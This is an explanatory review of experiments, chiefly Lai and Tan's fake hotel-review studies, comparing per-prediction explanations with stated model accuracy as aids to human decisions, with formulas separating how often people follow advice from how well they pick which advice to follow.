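# Do explanations of an algorithm's individual predictions improve human accuracy more than a general assurance of its quality?

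## What is being compared and how accuracy is measured

In algorithmic decision support, a computer model recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Banks use it for loans, employers for hiring and hospitals for diagnosis. In a typical experiment, a participant looks at a case, sees the model's recommendation and gives an answer, which the researchers score against the truth. The recommendation is sometimes wrong, and a person who notices can overrule it, but people do this less well than designers hope. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, note that in many experiments the person and the algorithm together score below the algorithm alone.

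Researchers have tried to improve human accuracy by giving people more information about the algorithm. An individualised explanation is information about why the algorithm made a particular prediction. A general assurance is a statement about the algorithm's overall quality, and it is the same for every case. A general assurance given as a number is called a stated accuracy, and it may be true or false.

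Lai and Tan (2019) tested both explanations and a general assurance in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. They asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented, with help from a simple model that gives every word a weight and adds up the weights. The explanation screen showed the model's prediction above the review and shaded the review's ten most heavily weighted words in blue, with the darkest blue for the heaviest. The assurance screen had no shading and showed the prediction with the sentence "It has an accuracy of approximately 87%." Each participant judged 20 reviews, and the accuracy sentence was the same for every review. The figure was accurate, since the model had correctly classified 87% of a held-out set of reviews.

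Shaded words are a feature-based explanation, one that shows which parts of the input weighed most in the prediction. Lai and Tan also shaded words at random for some participants as a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the prediction. Two other aids in this literature are confidence scores and outcome feedback. A confidence score is the algorithm's estimate of how likely it is to be right in a given case. Like an explanation, it varies from case to case, but it gives no reasons. Outcome feedback means showing people the correct answer after each decision.

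### Instead of an assurance, or on top of one

Researchers can test explanations as a replacement for assurances or as an addition to them. To learn whether an explanation works better than an assurance, they compare people who see only the explanation with people who see only the assurance. To learn whether an explanation adds anything to an assurance, they compare people who see both with people who see only the assurance.

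Comparing explanations with a statement of the model's accuracy can give a different answer from testing whether explanations help people who already have that figure. If shaded words raise human accuracy only by making the model look competent, they might do as well as the figure when each is shown alone, but add almost nothing once people have read it. If the shading helps people spot particular errors, it could again do as well as the figure alone, but showing both would raise human accuracy more than showing either one. The second comparison matters more to a designer who already has a trustworthy accuracy figure, since stating it takes only one sentence.

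In Lai and Tan's experiment, which addresses the first comparison, people were similarly accurate with either screen. Lai and Tan left the accuracy figure off the explanation screens to avoid priming people too strongly, so no group saw both. A third common design addresses neither comparison, because researchers show one group only the recommendation and another group the recommendation with an explanation. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used this design with hotel reviews and gave neither group a performance figure. If the explanation group does better in such a study, the explanation may have helped people judge individual cases, or it may have raised their general trust in the algorithm, as an assurance would.

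### Accuracy when there are two possible answers

Suppose a task has two possible answers, such as genuine or fake, and the algorithm is right with probability *a*. The follow rate is the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the advice. It is *r* when the advice is correct and *w* when the advice is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

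The final answer is right in two situations. In the first, the algorithm is right and the person follows it, which happens in a share *a·r* of all cases. In the second, the algorithm is wrong and the person rejects it, which happens in a share (1 − *a*)·(1 − *w*). Adding them gives

accuracy = *a·r* + (1 − *a*)·(1 − *w*)

The second term is correct only when there are two possible answers, because then anyone who rejects the wrong one chooses the right one. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) base their analysis in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* on the same sum, and they point out that with three or more options a person can overrule a mistaken recommendation and still be wrong.

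Suppose some information makes people follow the algorithm more often, so that both *r* and *w* rise by *d*. Accuracy gains *a·d* from the correct advice and loses (1 − *a*)·*d* from the wrong advice, for a net change of (2*a* − 1)·*d*. If the algorithm is right 80% of the time, following it ten percentage points more often raises accuracy by six points. If it is right half the time, accuracy doesn't change, and if it is right less often than that, accuracy falls.

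In a hypothetical example, people initially follow 70% of an algorithm's correct advice and 70% of its wrong advice. A general assurance of the algorithm's quality raises both rates to 80%. An explanation of each prediction instead leaves the rate for correct advice at 70% and lowers the rate for wrong advice to 40%.

| What people see | Follow correct advice (*r*) | Follow wrong advice (*w*) | Accuracy if *a* = 0.8 | Accuracy if *a* = 0.5 |
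|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 70% | 70% | 62% | 50% |
| With the assurance | 80% | 80% | 68% | 50% |
| With the explanation | 70% | 40% | 68% | 65% |

For the 80% algorithm, accuracy starts at 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. It rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 with the assurance and to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68 with the explanation. Reporting only average accuracy would hide a difference in behaviour between the two groups. Discrimination, the follow rate on correct advice minus the follow rate on wrong advice, stayed at zero with the assurance and rose to 30 points with the explanation. If the algorithm were right half the time and people behaved the same way, accuracy would be 15 points higher with the explanation than with the assurance.

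Experiments differ in how often the model is right on the test cases. Lai and Tan's participants judged the whole held-out set, on which the model was right 87% of the time, so each ten points of extra following added 7.4 points of accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues used a model with 86% accuracy on much the same task, but they picked test reviews so that its advice was right on half of them, to isolate people's ability to tell good advice from bad. On such a set, an assurance cannot raise expected accuracy by making people more compliant. It would also mislead participants, because the model's 86% accuracy would not apply to the reviews they were judging. The choice of test cases therefore partly determines which kind of information improves accuracy more.

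### How much people follow, and which advice they follow

Schoeffer and colleagues name the two things that the example pulls apart. The quantity of reliance is how much advice people follow overall. The quality of reliance is how well they choose which advice to follow. Rearranging the accuracy formula gives each its own term. If *F* is the overall follow rate and *D* is discrimination, then

accuracy = (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)·*F* + 2*a*(1 − *a*)·*D*

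When *D* is zero, only the first two terms remain, and accuracy rises linearly with how often people follow the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues derive the same line for people who cannot tell correct advice from wrong, and show that on average such people never beat the algorithm. As the algorithm's accuracy *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the multiplier for following rises from 0 to 0.8 and the multiplier for discrimination falls from 0.5 to 0.18.

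How much of an algorithm's advice people follow does not determine how accurate they are. In Schoeffer and colleagues' illustration, an algorithm makes ten recommendations, seven of them correct, and a person follows seven. If those are the seven correct ones, the person gets everything right. If the person follows all three wrong ones and only four of the correct ones, accuracy is 40%. Accuracy alone also doesn't show how much advice people followed. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two explanations that each raise accuracy from 50% to 60% with this 70% accurate algorithm, so anyone who looked only at that gain would recommend both. The first lowers the share of recommendations people follow from 50% to 30%, and all the ones they still follow are correct. The second raises the share from 50% to 90%, and all the ones they still reject are correct.

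Trust calibration, the match between reliance and reliability, can be divided in the same way. Calibration to the system means relying on the algorithm as much as its overall record warrants, while calibration to the case means relying on it when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong. A general assurance describes the overall record, so it would be expected to affect calibration to the system. Supporters of explanations hope they will improve calibration to the case.

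Calibration to the system is not enough to show that people are making good decisions. Perfect decisions require a follow rate equal to the algorithm's accuracy, but people can reach that rate while rejecting mostly correct advice. In the example, the assurance brought the overall follow rate to 80%, exactly the algorithm's accuracy. Under the overall definition that Schoeffer and colleagues use, this is not over-reliance, which begins once people follow a larger share of advice than the algorithm gets right. But these people cannot tell which fifth of the advice is bad, so they reject recommendations more or less at random, and most of what they reject is correct. They score 68%, when they would have scored 80% by following every recommendation. Schemmer and colleagues state the general rule that, to perform best, people who cannot detect an algorithm's errors should always follow it if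 it does better than they do and never follow it if it does worse.

To quantify this distinction, Guo and colleagues first calculate the best score an ideal decision-maker could get by choosing, case by case, between the person's own answer and the algorithm's. They then require this decision-maker to follow the algorithm as often as the participants did, but let it choose the best cases in which to do so. The drop from the first score to the second is the reliance loss, which results from following the algorithm too often or too rarely. The drop from the second score to the participants' actual score is the discrimination loss, which results from following the algorithm in the wrong cases.

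Guo and colleagues applied this calculation to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an algorithm's help. Participants followed the algorithm more than was ideal, but adjusting their general level of trust would have improved their performance very little. Nearly all of the gap between them and the ideal decision-maker came from following the algorithm on the wrong questions. The calculation tends to overstate how well an ideal decision-maker could do, because that decision-maker learns from the same data on which it is scored, but Guo and colleagues confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious version.

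Their work also gives reason not to assume that each kind of information affects only one kind of calibration. In their reanalysis of Lai and Tan's data, discrimination loss was smaller with the stated accuracy than with the shaded words. Whether an assurance changes only how often people follow the algorithm overall therefore needs to be tested.

### Following advice and merely agreeing with it

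Follow rates also have a weakness, because they count agreement even when the advice didn't cause it. Suppose a participant never looks at the advice and is right 70% of the time, whether or not the algorithm is right. In a two-answer task, this person agrees with 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice, which gives a discrimination score of 40 points even though the advice had no influence.

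Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by asking for an answer before the advice appears and another one after it. They discard the cases in which the first answer already matched the advice. Two rates remain:

- Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person began with a wrong answer and received correct advice. It is the share in which the person switched.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the person began with a correct answer and received wrong advice. It is the share in which the person held firm.

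The participant who ignores the advice now scores 0 on relative AI reliance and 1 on relative self-reliance, which is a fair description. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as reliance that makes people more accurate with the advice than either they or the algorithm would be alone.

This standard for appropriate reliance is demanding, because an explanation can improve discrimination a good deal and still not meet it. In the worked example with the 80% algorithm, both groups reach only 68%, so neither meets the standard. Even if the explanation stopped people from following any wrong advice, their accuracy would rise only to 76% with *r* still at 70%. With the 50% algorithm, the explanation group's 65% exceeds the algorithm's accuracy, so whether the group meets the standard depends on how well people do unaided.

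Researchers have not settled on one measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on advice appropriately. Ten counted how often people accepted wrong advice or rejected correct advice, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two measured whether the technology's influence on the person was helpful or harmful. Final accuracy was the most common measure, reported in 16 of the 22, but Raees and Papangelis caution that it cannot be used to tell whether the reliance behind it was appropriate. They separate reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. Lai and Tan, however, use "trust" to mean the share of cases in which people followed the model, which this report calls the follow rate.

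Twenty of the 22 experiments collected a first answer before showing the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues observe that this design differs from many real decisions, in which people make no independent first judgement, and that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. Lai and Tan showed the recommendation from the start, so they could measure whether people agreed with it but not whether it changed their minds.

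### When answers are numbers

Follow rates break down when the answer is a price or a forecast, because people rarely copy a number exactly and often move part of the way towards it. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes, a count of how often people switch to the advice does not carry over to numerical estimates, while the weight of advice does. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give the standard formula:

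weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Say a person first values an apartment at $1.0 million, the model recommends $1.4 million, and the person settles on $1.2 million. The weight of advice is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. It would be 0 if the person had kept the first estimate and 1 if the person had adopted the model's figure.

The first estimate is essential here too. The apartment-price experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) at first measured only how close people's final prices came to the model's, and a later experiment added a first estimate. Two people may both finish at $1.35 million when the model recommends $1.4 million. If one started at $1.0 million and the other at $1.35 million, the advice carried a weight of 0.875 for the first person and zero for the second.

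Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found that people gave advice an average weight of 0.39, meaning they moved 39% of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's. People discount advice even though a simple average of two independent and equally good estimates, a weight of 0.5, would usually be more accurate. A recent forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), reports a weight of 0.38 for one of its AI advisers. In the pooled data, people moved 32% of the way when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. These descriptions work much like general assurances, and they changed how much people relied on the advice. Bailey and colleagues could not rule out publication bias, and their correction for it lowers the high-quality figure to 41%.

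The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) points out, because the formula then divides by zero. Researchers usually record a move away from the advice as zero, as if the person had ignored it. The apartment experiments used absolute distances, which count a move away from the advice the same as a move towards it. Averages can also mislead. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30%. This person's mean weight is 0.3, although they never compromise between their own estimate and the advice.

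The main limitation of the weight of advice for this comparison is that it measures how far people moved toward the advice, not whether they should have. A weight of 0.8 is sensible when the model's price is close to the truth but harms accuracy when the price is far off. To measure how well people discriminate between good and bad advice, researchers have to compare the weight people give to each. The apartment experiments included two oddly configured apartments that the model overpriced, one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, to test whether people would follow the model there too.

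## The fake-review experiment that compared the two directly

In an early experiment with hotel reviews, Lai and Tan compared explanations of an algorithm's predictions with a statement of its accuracy. They also report how often each group followed correct advice and wrong advice, so readers can tell better judgement from greater compliance.

### The task and the conditions

The experiment used an existing collection of 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half were genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, invented the other half. Lai and Tan trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that here ignored word order, on 80% of the reviews and kept the remaining 320 for the test. They chose this task partly because it is very hard for people but not for the model.

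Each condition had 80 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, who judged 20 test reviews apiece. This gave 1,600 decisions per condition, or five per review. Participants first practised on three reviews, seeing the correct answer after each, and had to pass an attention check. Lai and Tan paid them five cents per review plus two cents for each correct answer. The incentive to be accurate was small, since going from 10 correct answers to 17, roughly the model's level, raised a participant's pay only from $1.20 to $1.34.

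Four of the nine groups never saw the model's prediction. A control group saw only the review. Two groups saw the review with its ten most heavily weighted words marked, either all in one colour or in graded shades of blue as a heatmap. A fourth group saw the review beside the two most similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one deceptive. Lai and Tan did not show whether a marked word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive", because that would have revealed the prediction.

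The other five groups saw the prediction, in a sentence such as "The machine predicts that the below review is genuine." One group saw only this, and another also read that the model's accuracy was approximately 87%. The remaining three each saw the prediction with either the heatmap, the two similar reviews or a random heatmap. The random heatmap shaded as many words as the real one, but Lai and Tan chose the words at random. The interface was otherwise identical, so participants had no sign that the shading was meaningless.

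### Accuracy in each condition

Unaided participants were right 51.1% of the time, which is about chance. Explanations shown without the prediction raised accuracy only slightly, to 54.4% with the similar reviews, 55.9% with single-colour highlighting and 57.6% with the heatmap. The gains from both kinds of highlighting were statistically significant, but the gain from the similar reviews fell just short of significance (p = 0.056).

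Lai and Tan suspect that the highlighting might not have provided even this small benefit without examples like those in the practice reviews. One was a deceptive review with many highlighted uses of "my", and a participant reported looking for the same pattern in later reviews.

Seeing the prediction made a larger difference, and any addition to the prediction made a further one:

| What people saw | Human accuracy | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination (points) |
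|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 61.9% | 65.1% | 60.0% | 5.1 |
| Prediction and random heatmap | 69.3% | 74.5% | 65.9% | 8.6 |
| Prediction and similar reviews | 69.7% | 75.5% | 69.8% | 5.7 |
| Prediction and real heatmap | 72.5% | 79.4% | 74.1% | 5.3 |
| Prediction and stated accuracy | 74.6% | 81.1% | 69.8% | 11.3 |

All four additions improved accuracy significantly over the prediction alone (p < 0.001 for each). The real heatmap added 10.6 points and the stated accuracy added 12.7. Lai and Tan describe the two as comparable, but they don't report a test comparing them directly. With 1,600 decisions in each group, the margin of error on the 2.1-point gap is about three points, so the gap is too small to show that either was better.

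The random heatmap added 7.4 points, about 70% of the gain from the real one, so most of the benefit did not depend on the heatmap actually explaining the prediction.

No group came near the model's own accuracy of 87%, which any participant could have expected to match by accepting every prediction. Participants fell short mostly because they rejected correct predictions. The stated-accuracy group rejected correct predictions on about 16% of all reviews and accepted wrong ones on another 9%. Among people who saw only the prediction, the figures were 30% and 8%.

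### Following more or judging better

The accuracy formula shows how the follow rates produced these scores. The model was right on 87% of the reviews, so for people who saw only the prediction

accuracy = 0.87 × 65.1% + 0.13 × (100% − 60.0%) = 61.8%

which matches the reported 61.9% apart from rounding. The formula reproduces the other four scores equally closely.

People who saw the real heatmap followed correct advice 14.3 points more often than people who saw only the prediction, and they followed wrong advice 14.1 points more often. The model was right 87% of the time, so following more correct advice raised accuracy by 0.87 × 14.3 = 12.4 points, while following more wrong advice lowered it by 0.13 × 14.1 = 1.8 points. Together, these account for the whole gain of 10.6 points. Discrimination, the gap between how often people followed correct advice and how often they followed wrong advice,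 rose only from 5.1 points to 5.3. People with the heatmap scored higher because they accepted more predictions from a mostly correct model.

With the stated accuracy, people followed correct advice 16.0 points more often and wrong advice 9.8 points more often, so discrimination rose from 5.1 to 11.3 points. This is surprising, because a sentence that is the same for every review cannot show which predictions are wrong, so any improvement had to come from the participants' own reading. Perhaps people who knew that the model erred on about one review in eight disagreed with it mainly on the reviews they felt surest about. Lai and Tan did not test this, and they call for more evidence on why people trust some predictions and not others.

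Stating the model's accuracy helped mainly by getting people to follow the model more often, which accounts for 11.2 points of the gain. Better discrimination, meaning choosing better when to follow the model, accounts for 1.4 points. When a model is right 87% of the time, following it more often matters so much that even doubling discrimination adds little.

The heatmap's benefit would have disappeared if people had followed advice at the same rates on reviews where the model was right only half the time. They would have scored 52.6% with the prediction alone and 52.7% with the heatmap. With the stated accuracy they would have scored 55.7%, although the 87% figure would have been false for those reviews.

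The real heatmap also did no better than the random one at helping people reject mistakes. People followed the model significantly more often with the real heatmap (78.7% of the time) than with the random one (73.4%), and Lai and Tan infer that the real word weights gave people useful information, beyond a placebo effect. But the real heatmap raised the follow rate by 4.9 points on correct advice and by 8.2 points on wrong advice, so it may simply have been more convincing, including when the model was wrong.

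This is plausibly because the heatmap highlighted the words that weighed most in the prediction, so when the model made a mistake, participants usually saw the evidence that had led to it. They also could not see which way each word counted. Someone who noticed that "my" was dark blue did not learn whether the model treated it as a sign of a genuine review or a fake one, and so had little basis for disagreeing.

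Answers to the exit survey fit the same explanation. Among people who saw the prediction and the real heatmap, those who said the hints had influenced them were right 77.6% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the rest. Lai and Tan also found a significant difference of this kind in the random-heatmap group, where the shading was uninformative. People influenced by the hints probably accepted more of the model's predictions, which in this experiment improves accuracy.

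### How few decisions involved wrong advice

The figures for wrong advice are based on little data. The model misjudged about 42 of the 320 test reviews, and each review was judged five times per condition, so about 210 of the 1,600 decisions in each condition involved wrong advice. Participants followed wrong advice 74.1% of the time with the real heatmap and 69.8% with the stated accuracy, a difference of about nine decisions.

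If every decision were independent, each follow rate on wrong advice would have a margin of error of about six points either way, and the difference between two discrimination scores would have a margin of nine or ten points. Stated accuracy beat the real heatmap by 6.0 points of discrimination and the prediction alone by 6.2, so both differences could be due to chance. The true margins are probably wider, because each participant made 20 decisions and each review appeared five times.

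Lai and Tan tested a narrower question, whether people in a given group followed correct advice more often than wrong advice. The difference was significant in the groups shown the stated accuracy (p < 0.001) or the random heatmap (p = 0.015), but not in those shown the prediction alone, the similar reviews or the real heatmap. These tests do not show that any group was better than another at telling correct advice from wrong advice. The significant result for the random heatmap, whose shading carried no information, is a reason not to read much into them.

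The finding about the heatmap is firmer than the finding about the stated accuracy. Both the heatmap's effect on overall compliance and the conclusion that compliance produced most of the gain rest on all 1,600 decisions. Given the data, the heatmap could have helped or harmed discrimination by several points, but with a model that was 87% accurate, even a nine-point change would have moved human accuracy by only about two points. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis found that discrimination fell less with the stated accuracy than with the heatmap, but it used the same decisions, so it is not independent confirmation.

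Participants could agree with the model without being influenced by its advice, but such agreement has little effect on these scores. If participants had ignored the model and been right 51.1% of the time, their discrimination score would have been only about two points, provided their mistakes were unrelated to the model's.

### False claims about the model's accuracy

Lai and Tan next tested how much the number in the accuracy sentence mattered. They told new groups that the model was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate, although it was the same model and still right on 87% of the reviews. Two more groups read the 60% or 50% claim with the percentage also explained as a frequency. The 50% claim added "which means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times."

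| Claim about the model | Followed the model | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | 64.4% | 61.9% |
| 50%, with frequency | 66.8% | 65.1% |
| 50% | 74.5% | 70.1% |
| 60%, with frequency | 74.3% | 69.6% |
| 60% | 76.9% | 72.7% |
| 70% | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| 87% (true) | 79.6% | 74.6% |

Stating the model's true accuracy of 87% raised the follow rate by 15.2 points over making no claim. Stating an accuracy of 50% still raised it by 10.1 points, so about two thirds of the assurance's effect appeared even when the claimed accuracy was no better than chance.

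Lai and Tan find this counterintuitive and connect it with earlier research showing that ordinary people, and even doctors, struggle to act on numbers. But a similar follow rate across claims of 60%, 70% and 87% accuracy doesn't prove that participants misunderstood the claims. Someone who would score 51% alone and cannot detect the model's errors should accept every prediction in all three cases. However, participants did not know how badly they would do alone, so few probably reasoned this way.

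Participants followed the model more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy, although the 50% claim gave them no reason to. Lai and Tan conclude that any mention of accuracy, high or low, increases trust. The random heatmap had a similar effect, raising the follow rate from 64.4% to 73.4%. An extra detail on the screen seems to have made the prediction more persuasive whether or not the detail supported it.

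Restating 50% as "5 out of 10 times" removed most of the claim's effect. The follow rate fell from 74.5% to 66.8%, and neither the follow rate nor human accuracy differed significantly from those of the group that read no claim. Rewording the 60% claim in the same way had much less effect, lowering the follow rate from 76.9% to 74.3%. The frequency wording may have worked at 50% because it made clear that the model did no better than guessing. The result is not evidence that frequencies lead people to adjust their reliance to every level of accuracy.

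These groups also show that better calibration can accompany lower accuracy. People who read "5 out of 10 times" matched their reliance to the claim better than people who read only the percentage, but they scored five points lower. The claim understated the model's accuracy, so they relied on the model too little, while participants who disregarded the low number did better by accident.

### Do explanations preserve more human agency?

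Lai and Tan favour the heatmap over the statement that the model is 87% accurate, although people were slightly less accurate with the heatmap. They arrange their conditions on a spectrum from full human agency, where people decide alone, to full automation. They regard the accuracy statement as a strong push towards the model's answer and the heatmap as a weaker one. They argue that if people are about equally accurate with either, the heatmap may be preferable because it leaves people more in charge of the decision.

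Lai and Tan make this argument because they are concerned with decisions such as bail or the removal of false news, where they think full automation is wrong on legal and ethical grounds. A heatmap lets people judge whether the highlighted words are good reasons for the prediction, while an accuracy figure only gives them a reason to defer to the algorithm.

But Lai and Tan assumed the order of the conditions on their spectrum and did not measure agency. The behaviour they did measure gives the claim little support. People overruled the model about equally often with the heatmap (21.3% of the time) and with the stated accuracy (20.4%). People with the heatmap were also no better at choosing which predictions to overrule. About 16% of the predictions they overruled were wrong, compared with about 19% in the stated-accuracy group. If people had overruled predictions at random, 13% of those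 would have been wrong.

The time people took is more favourable to the argument. Lai and Tan report that participants shown the stated accuracy finished fastest of all nine groups, averaging 8.3 minutes against about 11 minutes overall. People with the heatmap spent longer, and some of that extra time may have gone into thinking about the reviews or reading the highlights. Any extra thought did not help them catch more errors.

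The random heatmap increased compliance by nine points without giving anyone a reason to comply. If a meaningless display can influence people this much, part of the real heatmap's influence probably also bypassed their judgement, and influence that bypasses judgement is a poor example of agency. The accuracy sentence has the same weakness, since a claim of 50% also increased compliance, but a true accuracy figure is at least directly relevant to whether to defer. Lai and Tan cite a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that judges must be "made aware of the limitations of risk assessment tools." Giving judges a tool's true error rate does this more directly than showing them highlighted words.

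### Substitutes, not additions

The design's main limit is that no group saw both an explanation and the stated accuracy, so the experiment cannot show what either adds to the other.

Both kinds of information raised accuracy mainly by making people follow the model more, so the heatmap might have been redundant for people who had already read the 87% figure. But those people still rejected a fifth of the predictions, so the heatmap could have led them to follow the model even more. The results are consistent with either possibility.

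The task also favoured anything that made participants follow the model's advice more often, because they could barely tell genuine reviews from invented ones and the model was far better at it. Lai and Tan caution that results may differ where people are more skilled or the model is weaker. They also note that their explanations came from an unusually simple model, and that explanations of more complicated models may be even harder to interpret.

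### Teaching people to read the explanations

In a follow-up paper, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) proposed that the highlights had helped so little because people needed training before they could use them. In these reviews the word "Chicago" is a sign of deception, because people who imagine a hotel stay tend to name the city instead of particular places in it. A reader who only sees "Chicago" highlighted is unlikely to work that out.

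They therefore wrote tutorials. One listed guidelines from published research, for example that invented reviews use more superlatives and genuine ones give more detail about space, such as the size of a bathroom. Others took people through ten example reviews with feedback and highlighted words. The researchers then ran three experiments on the same task, having registered their hypotheses in advance. Each experiment had 480 participants, 80 per condition.

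The first experiment tested people after the tutorial without further help. *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, 2022) reports accuracy of 54.6% without a tutorial and between 57.8% and 60.9% with one, and only two of the five tutorials produced a significant gain. People's opinion of a tutorial was a poor guide to its effect. Ten randomly chosen examples led to the highest accuracy, but only 61% of the people who used them called them useful. In the group given both guidelines and selected examples, 90% called the tutorial useful, but accuracy was 59.2%.

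In the second experiment everyone took that combined tutorial and then received different kinds of help while judging the reviews:

| Help after the tutorial | Human accuracy | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | n/a | n/a |
| Highlights without direction | 57.8% | n/a | n/a |
| Highlights with direction | 70.7% | n/a | n/a |
| The same, plus prediction | 72.3% | 77.5% | 61.1% |
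| The same, plus guidelines | 70.5% | 76.4% | 65.8% |
| The same, plus stated accuracy | 74.0% | 80.7% | 70.5% |

The new highlights used green for words that counted towards "genuine" and red for words that counted towards "deceptive". Participants who saw them were 12.9 points more accurate than another group in the same experiment who saw blue highlights, a significant difference. Adding the prediction, the guidelines and the accuracy statement did not significantly improve accuracy further.

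Lai and colleagues see this as encouraging for human agency, since trained people did well without seeing the prediction. But the coloured words nearly reveal that prediction. The model adds up word weights, so it probably classifies a review with mostly dark red words as deceptive. In 2019 Lai and Tan had for this reason not shown whether each word counted towards deceptive or genuine. Participants may have learned to judge the reviews better, or they may have inferred the model's prediction from the colours, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

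The last row of the table shows the closest either study came to combining an explanation with an assurance. Participants who had the coloured words, the prediction and the guidelines also read that the model was approximately 86% accurate. They followed correct advice 4.3 points more often and wrong advice 4.7 points more often than people given the same material without that sentence, and their accuracy was 3.5 points higher. Neither the increase in accuracy nor the increase in the overall follow rate was significant. Going by these estimates, the assurance made people somewhat more likely to follow the advice, but no better at telling correct advice from wrong.

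This comparison shows what an assurance adds to an explanation but not the reverse, because no group in the experiment saw the prediction and the stated accuracy without the highlights. The closest group, from 2019, scored 74.6% with only the prediction and one sentence about accuracy. The 2020 participants, who also had a tutorial, coloured words and guidelines, scored 74.0%. The two experiments recruited and paid people separately, so the similar scores are only suggestive, but they give no sign that the extra material helped people more than the sentence alone.

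Discrimination was higher in the 2020 data, at 16.4 points for people who saw the coloured words and the prediction, compared with 5.3 points for those who saw the blue heatmap in 2019. Some of that increase may have nothing to do with catching the model's errors. After the tutorial, people could reach 60.4% accuracy unaided, and someone that accurate who ignored the advice could show discrimination of about 21 points if their mistakes were unrelated to the model's. The true baseline is unknown because the tutorial taught people the model's own patterns, so their mistakes probably overlapped with its mistakes. The experiment had no trained group that saw only the prediction, so it cannot show what the highlights contributed.

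A third experiment compared highlights from two models, again without showing the prediction. The simple classifier was 86.3% accurate on the test reviews, and BERT, a neural language model, was 90.9% accurate. The researchers produced BERT's highlights in two ways. One used the model's internal attention weights, which don't indicate whether a word suggests the review is fake or genuine. The other used LIME, which does indicate this and works by approximating the model with a simpler one around a single prediction.

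Participants were more accurate with highlights from the simple classifier than with highlights from BERT, the more accurate model. Among trained participants, accuracy was 72.8% with the simple classifier's highlights, 64.9% with BERT's LIME highlights and 58.2% with its attention highlights. Training improved accuracy with all three, most of all with the simple classifier's highlights, where untrained participants scored 64.1%. BERT would have ranked higher under a general assurance of quality because it has the better record. How much people learn from a model's explanations evidently depends on how easily they can understand its reasons, which can't be judged from its overall accuracy.

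## Adding explanations when people already know the algorithm's accuracy

Lai and Tan never showed one group both the accuracy figure and the shaded words, so only other experiments can measure what an explanation adds for people who already know the algorithm's accuracy.

### What people infer from an explanation

Sensible reasons are some evidence of a good algorithm. Suppose a participant thinks an algorithm is equally likely to be 60% or 90% accurate, and so expects it to be right 75% of the time. The participant also believes that the better algorithm would give sensible-looking explanations for 80% of its predictions and the worse one for 50%. If the first five explanations all look sensible, the probability that this is the better algorithm rises from 50% to

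0.8⁵ / (0.8⁵ + 0.5⁵) = 91%

and the participant's estimate of its accuracy rises from 75% to 87%. Someone who expects to be right 80% of the time alone would now have a good reason to defer to the algorithm, even if none of the five explanations gave any clue to whether that particular prediction was right. If the researchers had said at the start that the algorithm was 90% accurate, and the participant had believed them, the explanations would not have changed the estimate at all.

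Without an accuracy figure, an experiment measures the combined effect of what an explanation reveals about the case and how much it reassures people about the algorithm. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work for the view that the presence of an explanation increases trust by itself. Giving everyone the figure should remove most of this added reassurance, but perhaps not all, because people don't treat such figures rationally. Lai and Tan's participants followed the model more often even when the screen claimed it was only 50% accurate.

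### What participants need to know

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call participants' decisions flawed only if a perfectly rational person given the same information could work out the best choice. That person would need to know the available choices, the possible truths and how the researchers will score each answer. They would also need enough information about how the algorithm's output relates to the truth to calculate how likely each possible truth is.

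Hullman and colleagues give the example of an imaginary study of flight bookings. Participants see details of a flight, a model's prediction of whether it will run late and the model's confidence, and then decide whether to book. One group also sees how each detail contributed to the prediction. All participants know that the model is 80% accurate on the flights in the study, and they lose 50 cents from a $10 payment for each wrong decision. The group with explanations follows wrong predictions more often than the other group, and the imaginary researchers conclude that explanations promote over-reliance.

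Hullman and colleagues reject that conclusion. The participants had an accuracy figure, but nobody told them how often flights run late, and the description of the confidence score leaves its exact meaning unclear. Even a rational participant could not have worked out the best choice, so the researchers have no basis for calling any choice a mistake.

The missing delay rate matters a great deal. Suppose the model is right about 80% of the flights that run late and 80% of those that don't. If half of all flights run late, a predicted delay is correct 80% of the time. If only one flight in five runs late, the probability is

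(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%

The model is 80% accurate in both cases, but its delay warnings are much less reliable in the second. People can therefore know a model's accuracy and still be unable to judge a particular prediction.

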